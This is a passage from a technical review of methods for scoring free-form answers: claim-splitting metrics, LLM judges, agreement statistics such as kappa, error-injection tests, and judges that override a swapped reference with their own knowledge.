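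For example, suppose the reference answer contains two claims, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that it is 1,000 feet high, and the candidate answer gives only the location. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues found in tests that this metric tracked increasing errors better than model judges did.

Counting claims instead of words gives a reversal more weight, but one reversal may still barely lower the score of a long answer. If one of ten claims is reversed, F1 is 0.90. *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported statements, is stricter because it rejects a statement if the source contradicts or fails to support any part of it.

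The result also depends on how the language model splits the sentence into claims. If the claims preserve both the permission and the exclusion in "The drug may be given to children only in hospital", the candidate without "only" has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, well below its token F1 of 0.94. But if the claims are "The drug may be given to children" and "The drug may be given in hospital", they omit the exclusion and the candidate can score 1. Ragas has a "low coverage" setting designed to omit details, and in its example "pioneering research on radioactivity" becomes "research on radioactivity".

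Splitting a sentence can also separate a claim from its condition. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses grammatical rules to find sentences that need further splitting. One rule looks for adverbial clauses, which add information such as a time or reason, and a repair program then splits the sentence there. "If" clauses are usually adverbial too, so the program could split "The drug is safe if the child is over five" and leave "The drug is safe" as a separate claim.

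Researchers have tried several ways to keep the context. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts the model to identify conditions and negations before splitting, and to make sure each claim keeps its meaning when read alone. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) adds missing context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]."

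*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) attaches qualifiers to the main claim but scores them separately. In its example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments," the population is the main claim, and the date and the exclusion are qualifiers. If only the date is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3, whereas a method that treats it as one claim would give it 0.

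On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for a method that keeps such sentences whole. However, the score covers only what an answer includes, so leaving out a condition does not lower it.

### Which answer to split

To catch omissions, a scorer has to split the reference into claims and look for each one in the candidate. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured how much this matters by having language models judge whether a reference fully supported, partly supported or did not support a candidate. Zhang instructed the models to split the candidate, the reference, both or neither.

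The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two candidates per question. One was always a copy of the reference. On ASQA, which has ambiguous questions, and QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers, the other candidate gave only half of the expected answers, so the correct label was "partly supported". On TruthfulQA, it was a wrong answer, typically a common misconception. The table shows average accuracy for three judges (Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite):

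| What the judge splits | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 63.1% | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| Reference | 92.5% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| Both | 81.9% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Neither | 75.6% | 99.4% | 95.6% |

Splitting the candidate worked worst on ASQA because every claim in an incomplete answer can be correct. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate, compared with 87% when it split the reference. Splitting the reference used 28–29% more tokens than judging the answers whole. On TruthfulQA, where the errors were wrong claims instead of omissions, the choice made little difference.

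The ranking depends on whether an incomplete answer should count as wrong. Zhang labelled 60 of the candidates and accepted nine ASQA answers that the original labels called incomplete. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution, while the reference also covered its passage through Congress. Under Zhang's labels, splitting the reference came last for all three judges and splitting the candidate came first, though the gaps were only three or four answers out of 60.

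## Language models as judges of answers

A developer can ask a language model whether a whole answer is correct, instead of splitting the answer into claims. A model judge can recognise a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference, and the developer can specify in its instructions which omissions and additions matter. But a model judge's mistakes are harder to predict than a formula's, and high agreement with human raters does not prove that it detects an added "not" or a missing "only".

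### What a judge receives and returns

A judge usually receives the question, the reference answer, the candidate answer and some grading rules. OpenAI wrote one widely used set of rules for SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, call this prompt the de facto standard for question answering and reprint it in full. It defines three grades:

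- **Correct:** the answer contains all the important information in the reference and contradicts none of it.
- **Incorrect:** some statement in the answer contradicts the reference, even if the answer hedges it.
- **Not attempted:** the answer leaves out important information but contradicts nothing.

Extra detail is allowed if it doesn't contradict the reference. If the reference contains more than the question asks for, the answer only has to supply what the question asks for. Numbers must be right to the last significant figure, so if the reference is "120k", "124k" is correct but "113k" is not. The prompt also includes examples of each grade, and the judge replies with a single letter.

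Applied to the parent's question about giving a drug to children at home, where the reference is "The drug may be given to children only in hospital", these rules give much better results than token F1:

| Candidate answer | Token F1 | Grade under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The drug may be given to children in hospital. | 0.94 | Not attempted |
| The drug may be given to children at home. | 0.71 | Incorrect |
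| No, only hospitals can give it to them. | 0.24 | Correct |
| No. | 0 | Correct |

The first grade is debatable, because one of the prompt's examples marks an incomplete list of names "incorrect" although the list contradicts nothing. Either way, the judge should not accept the answer. If the question were "Where may the drug be given to children?", the same answer would be complete and should count as correct. The rules therefore allow a missing "only" to matter for some questions and not others, but a model may still misapply them.

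Other judges get shorter instructions. In *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tell the judge to consider factual correctness, completeness and relevance, and to reply only "yes" or "no". Their prompt has no rules about extra detail or contradictions, so the judge has to decide how much these matter.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) used a method from the Ragas toolkit that allows partial credit. The judge compares the candidate answer with the reference twice, with their order swapped the second time, because judges can favour an answer based on its position. Each rating is 0, 2 or 4. The final score is the average of the two ratings divided by 4, so ratings of 4 and 2 give 0.75.

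### How often judges agree with people

AMA-Bench tests how well AI agents remember their own earlier actions, using questions about logs of tasks such as browsing the web or fixing software. Zhao and colleagues' judge was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. To check it, they had at least two people label each of 300 answers by GPT-5.2:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 190 | 7 |
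| Judge: incorrect | 15 | 88 |

The judge agreed with people on 278 of the 300 answers, or 92.7%. It wrongly accepted 7 of the 95 incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 15 of the 205 correct ones, about 7% of each. Because these errors partly cancel out, the judge's estimate of GPT-5.2's accuracy on the sample (65.7%) was close to the human figure (68.3%).

Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since both the judge and the people accepted about two thirds of the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

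> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.557, so kappa is (0.927 − 0.557) / (1 − 0.557), or about 0.83, which is good for free-form answers.

The judge's scores also differ from F1. Zhao and colleagues tested two memory systems, MemoRAG and Mem1, whose average F1 scores were almost the same (0.182 and 0.181). The judge accepted 46.1% of MemoRAG's answers but only 12.3% of Mem1's. People had checked the judge only on answers from GPT-5.2, so its error rate on these systems could be different.

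Some indirect evidence supports the judge. Zhao and colleagues connected six memory systems to the same agent and measured how often it completed its tasks. Across the systems, task success correlated with question-answering accuracy at 0.96 in one environment and 0.98 in another. These correlations suggest that the judge ranks systems sensibly, but they don't show whether its individual verdicts are correct.

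Han and colleagues compared many more judges. They had three trained raters score each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1, then gave the same task to 54 language models. The average kappa between two raters was 0.801. The highest average kappa between a model and the three raters was 0.813, for Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model. Larger models didn't always agree more closely with the raters. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, reached 0.812, while Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, reached 0.790.

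A model that agrees with each person slightly more than people agree with one another is not necessarily a better judge. It may make fewer careless mistakes, but Han and colleagues point out that it may also oversimplify difficult cases.

A high correlation with human scores is not enough to show that a judge scores accurately. A judge that scores every answer too low by the same amount has a perfect correlation with people, because it still puts the answers in the same order, but its scores are wrong. Of the 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human scores, but only 27 of these also had a kappa at least about as high as a typical person's.

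In both studies, people scored answers against the same reference that the judge saw. This makes the comparison fair but hides a weakness they share. If a candidate answer wrongly adds "only" and the reference doesn't mention other places, both the person and the judge may accept it, and the study then counts their shared mistake as agreement.

### Why agreement can hide missed reversals

If 2% of a system's answers reverse the meaning of the source, a judge that accepts all of those answers but makes no other mistakes still agrees with people 98% of the time.

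Correcting for chance agreement hardly helps. If people accept 700 of 1,000 answers, and the judge accepts those 700 plus the only 20 that reverse the meaning, the judge has missed every reversal. Yet its raw agreement with people is 98% and its kappa is 0.95, which both look excellent.

In the AMA-Bench sample of 300 answers, the judge accepted seven wrong ones. If 2% of the sample reversed the correct meaning, that would be six answers, and the judge could have accepted all six. Zhao and colleagues don't report what was wrong with the seven it accepted.

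A worse judge can have higher overall agreement. A judge that catches every reversal but wrongly rejects 8% of all answers has 92% agreement. Someone who needs to know whether a drug is safe would be better off with it than with a judge that has 98% agreement but misses reversals.

A larger random sample would help only if it were very large. A judge that misses 10% of reversals has just under a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 in a row, so a judge that does catch 29 in a row probably misses fewer than 10%. To find 29 reversals, people would have to check about 1,450 answers if 2% were reversed, or about 7,250 at 0.4%, the rate of negation errors in the medical notes described earlier. It takes much less work to create the errors deliberately and count how many the judge catches.

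### Injecting errors into answers

In 2024, Sumanth Doddapaneni and colleagues published FBI, an early test of this kind, with 2,400 altered answers covering 22 types of error. According to a summary by Gharsallah and colleagues, the judges tested missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases on average. They did better when they had a reference answer. The models in that study are long out of date, so its error rates are weak evidence about current judges.

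Gharsallah and colleagues published the full version of their own test in September 2026, although they ran the experiments in 2025. They wanted to know whether a score falls steadily as an answer gets worse. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions with reference answers of 250 to 700 characters, and made five versions of each answer:

1. A language model paraphrases the reference. This version, A0, should be fully correct.
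2. A program finds phrases that carry facts, such as dates, numbers, objects and descriptions. It leaves out any phrase that shares an important word with the question.
3. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the program divides the top-ranked ones into four groups.
4. A language model replaces the first group with plausible but false alternatives to make version A1. It then changes another group at each step, so that A4 contains the most errors.

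The judges compared each version with the reference, wrote an explanation, and then gave the version a score from 1 to 5. Gharsallah and colleagues also tested metrics that split answers into claims. They measured Kendall's tau between version number and score. An ideal scorer has a tau of −1, because its scores fall from each version to the next.

| Scorer | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Judge: Prometheus 2 (7 billion parameters) | −0.70 |
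| Judge: Phi-4 (14 billion) | −0.81 |
| Judge: Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | −0.86 |
| Claims split by Llama 3.3, then an entailment classifier | −0.94 |
| Ragas claims metric with GPT-4o mini | −0.95 |

The two rows for Llama 3.3 give the fairest comparison because the model is the same in both. It was more useful for splitting answers into claims than for scoring whole answers.

However, this test favours methods that count errors. A judge that gave the lowest score to any answer with one serious mistake would do badly because it would not separate A1 from A4, even though a judge should give that score to an answer that reverses the meaning. The test also included only small or medium-sized open models as judges.

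Another difficulty is that an altered answer can still answer the question correctly. For the question "Who breaks a tie in the US Senate?", the reference says that the Vice President "is only permitted to vote to resolve a tie". Version A4 changes "only permitted" to "freely permitted" and gets several dates and legal references wrong, but the Vice President still breaks the tie. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that changes like this may leave the main point intact. A judge that concentrated on the question could reasonably give all five versions a high score, but would do worse on the test as a result.

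The results also don't show how judges handle negation. Gharsallah and colleagues report no separate figures for it, and their program mostly replaces phrases instead of adding "not" to a verb. The program also protects phrases that share words with the question, so it tends not to reverse the point the question asks about.

### Injecting errors into the source

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted errors in the source passages instead of the answers. In one example, the passage says that attendance in the WNBA, the American women's basketball league, rose by 48% in Caitlin Clark's first season. They had a language model change the figure to 35% wherever it appeared. Another model then answered the question from the altered passages and wrote that attendance rose by 35%. A judge compared this answer with the original passages, without being told what had changed.

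This produces more natural mistakes than editing an answer directly. The answering model writes the answer in its own words, so the judge can't find the error just by comparing two nearly identical sentences. The judge has no reference answer, so it has to find the relevant facts in the passages. It returns a verdict, the claim it marks as wrong, the passage that contradicts that claim, an explanation and its confidence.

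Selvam and Ghosh used GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both to write answers and to judge them. Of the 300 sets of passages they altered, 275 passed all their checks. The judges caught the false claim in 84.6% of verdicts (1,025 of 1,212) when an answer simply repeated it, but in only 66.7% when the answer contradicted itself by also giving the true claim.

The judges may have caught somewhat more than 84.6% of the plainly wrong answers. One person reviewed nine apparent misses and found that three of the answers had not really adopted the false claim. If the same proportion held for all the misses, the judges would have caught about 89%, but nine cases are too few to rely on.

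False alarms seem to have been rare. The reviewer checked 25 verdicts in which a judge had flagged an answer that avoided the planted error. None was clearly a false alarm, and in 22 cases the judge had found another real mistake. One answer attributed an accounting rule to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, when the passages attributed it to a different body.

Selvam and Ghosh also tested whether a model might be lenient towards its own answers, by comparing its verdict on each answer it wrote with the verdicts of the other two models. The model that wrote the answer caught planted errors 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two, a difference well within the margin of error.

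The results provide very little evidence about how well the judges detect changes of negation. Only 15 of the 275 sets of passages involved a change of negation or of modality, such as turning "must" into "may", and Selvam and Ghosh give no separate results for them. Because those sets make up only about 5% of the total and the judges missed about 15% of the plainly wrong answers, the judges could have caught every change of negation or missed them all.

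Some other changes reversed the meaning without adding "not". In one, a jury's verdict for the defence became a verdict for the plaintiff, and in another, National Dog Month discouraged adoption instead of promoting it. These changes also have no separate results.

In two studies described earlier, GPT-5.6 Terra was fairly reliable at recognising reversed translations, but the judges that Chen, Chen and colleagues tested missed more than half of the changed restrictions. These results suggest that judges notice a plain reversal more easily than a lost restriction. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and tasks.

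Stronger models released since these tests may make fewer mistakes, but their general ability is not direct evidence that they do. A developer can easily test a new judge by adding and removing "not" and "only" in answers whose correct verdict is known.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge that interprets both answers correctly can still give the wrong verdict if it relies on its own knowledge instead of the reference. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. In one example, for the question "who is mowgli's main enemy in the jungle book", they changed the reference from "Shere Khan" to "Bing Russell", an actor. The prompt defines a correct answer as one that matches the reference, so the judge should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

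The researchers took questions from four datasets and swapped the reference answers in two ways. A random swap uses another question's answer of the same type, such as a person or a number. A plausible swap uses a believable mistake written by GPT-5. For each question, the researchers wrote one candidate answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the swapped reference. Each of 13 judges then scored both candidates against both references.

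The effect was largest for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows five of the judges, with all figures in percentages:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Matching answers rejected | Contradicting answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 69.7 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 86.0 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 67.9 | 18.8 |
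| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 7.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 |

The last two columns show results with the swapped references. GPT-4o rejected most answers, accepting 14.0% of those that matched the swapped reference and 14.5% of those that contradicted it, so the reference had almost no influence on its verdicts. Qwen3 4B Thinking made the opposite mistake and accepted most answers, including 76% of those that gave the true fact but contradicted the reference.

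GPT-5 lost only 2.3 percentage points, far less than GPT-4o. Model size alone doesn't explain the improvement, since some larger models in the study did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

Several results suggest that the judges' own knowledge caused the problem. A judge's accuracy hardly fell when the swapped reference matched the wrong answer the judge had given to the question. Accuracy fell more when the swapped reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. Swaps also reduced accuracy less on questions whose answers change quickly, where the models' knowledge is probably less firm.

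Better instructions helped only partly. Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only the question and the reference, and warned it that the reference might differ from its own knowledge. On the SciQ random swaps, accuracy then fell by 34.1 points instead of 48.7. Asking for reasoning before the verdict increased the drop to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had used outside knowledge to override the reference. With plausible swaps, reasoning reduced the drop slightly, from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

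Rejecting an absurd swap, such as an actor's name given as Mowgli's enemy, may be sensible because no real test would include it. Plausible swaps caused less harm, but GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ still fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5 lost at most 1.3 points on any of the four datasets.

A judge's own knowledge can also be useful, because real references are sometimes wrong, as with the NQ-Open question about Mexico's largest ethnic group. But a judge that uses its own knowledge follows the reference on some questions and its own beliefs on others, and the final score doesn't show which it used for each answer.

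This matters especially when the correct answer depends on an unusual restriction in the passage. Suppose the drug in the earlier example is a common painkiller that parents often give at home, but the leaflet covers a strong injectable form for hospital use only. A judge that relies on its general knowledge of the painkiller might reject "No, only hospitals can give it to them" and accept "Yes, it can be given at home", even though the reference contains the restriction.

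Questions about passages often concern this kind of exception. A company's travel policy or a building's safety rules may differ from normal practice, and the answer has to follow the document. Lee and colleagues swapped names, numbers and terms, so they did not test restrictions directly. Their results suggest that the risk is much smaller with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. But in most of its remaining errors on the SciQ swaps, GPT-5 wrongly accepted the familiar answer, which would be the dangerous mistake in the painkiller example.

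### Judges compared with human raters

Model judges are much cheaper than people when there are many answers to score. Han and colleagues' raters all had at least a bachelor's degree, and they completed training and a pilot of 350 tasks before the main work. Three of them scored each answer, for a total of 5,982 ratings. The 54 models produced almost 108,000 scores for the same answers. One person would need about 360 hours to produce as many at 300 answers an hour, the rate that Li and colleagues expected of their raters.

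A judge still takes far more computation than token F1, because a language model has to process the instructions and both answers every time. Small trained checkers need less. Gharsallah and colleagues cite MiniCheck, a 770-million-parameter model that matched GPT-4 at checking facts against documents for about one four-hundredth of the cost. They also cite evidence that adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" can raise the scores such checkers give, while prompted language models are harder to fool this way.

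Language-model judges are also more consistent than people in some respects. They don't get tired, and developers can reduce random variation by having the model always choose its most likely next word, as Lee and colleagues did. Selvam and Ghosh collected each verdict only once, so they could not measure how often a judge would give a different verdict on the same answer.

Two language models judging the same answers can disagree about as often as two people do. On the AMA-Bench sample, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of answers but with DeepSeek-V3.2 on only 84.7%. The first two human raters in the NQ-Open study agreed on 86.4%. The two studies used different answers, so these figures don't show whether models or people are more reliable judges.

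A majority vote among several people removes many careless mistakes because they rarely all make the same one, but it may work less well for models. All 13 judges that Lee and colleagues tested became less accurate on every dataset after random swaps. If most judges on a panel share a belief that conflicts with the reference, the majority vote will be wrong too.

Human and model judges both need the source passage to detect some errors, such as an unjustified "only". Zhao and colleagues' human raters worked from the question and the two answers. Giving a judge the passage makes each verdict more expensive and isn't always practical. The logs in AMA-Bench, for example, average about 57,500 tokens, and the longest has almost a million.

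A judge that has the passages can help a person check its verdict by citing one of them, so that the person can read that passage instead of all of them. In Selvam and Ghosh's test, when judges correctly flagged a planted error, they cited one of the altered passages in 94.0% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the judge and the model that wrote the answer.

The passage also has to be complete. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested models on South Korean fire-safety law, where one document often relies on another for a definition. For example, one rule depends on a building's floor area, but the method for measuring it is in a different law. They wrote multiple-choice questions that required two linked documents. Given both, Qwen3-32B answered correctly 86.1% of the time and GPT-4o 85.2%.

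They then removed the second document, so that the right choice was "cannot be answered with the given information". Qwen3-32B chose it only 54.4% of the time and GPT-4o 72.1%. Extra training on legal texts made the Qwen models better at answering with both documents but worse at recognising that one was missing.

These models were answering questions, but a model that judges answers against an incomplete passage must also decide whether the text is enough to answer the question. If the leaflet allows a drug to be given in hospital and a separate document forbids its use at home, a judge that sees only the leaflet should report that the leaflet doesn't cover home use, rather than approve the answer "Yes, it can be given at home".
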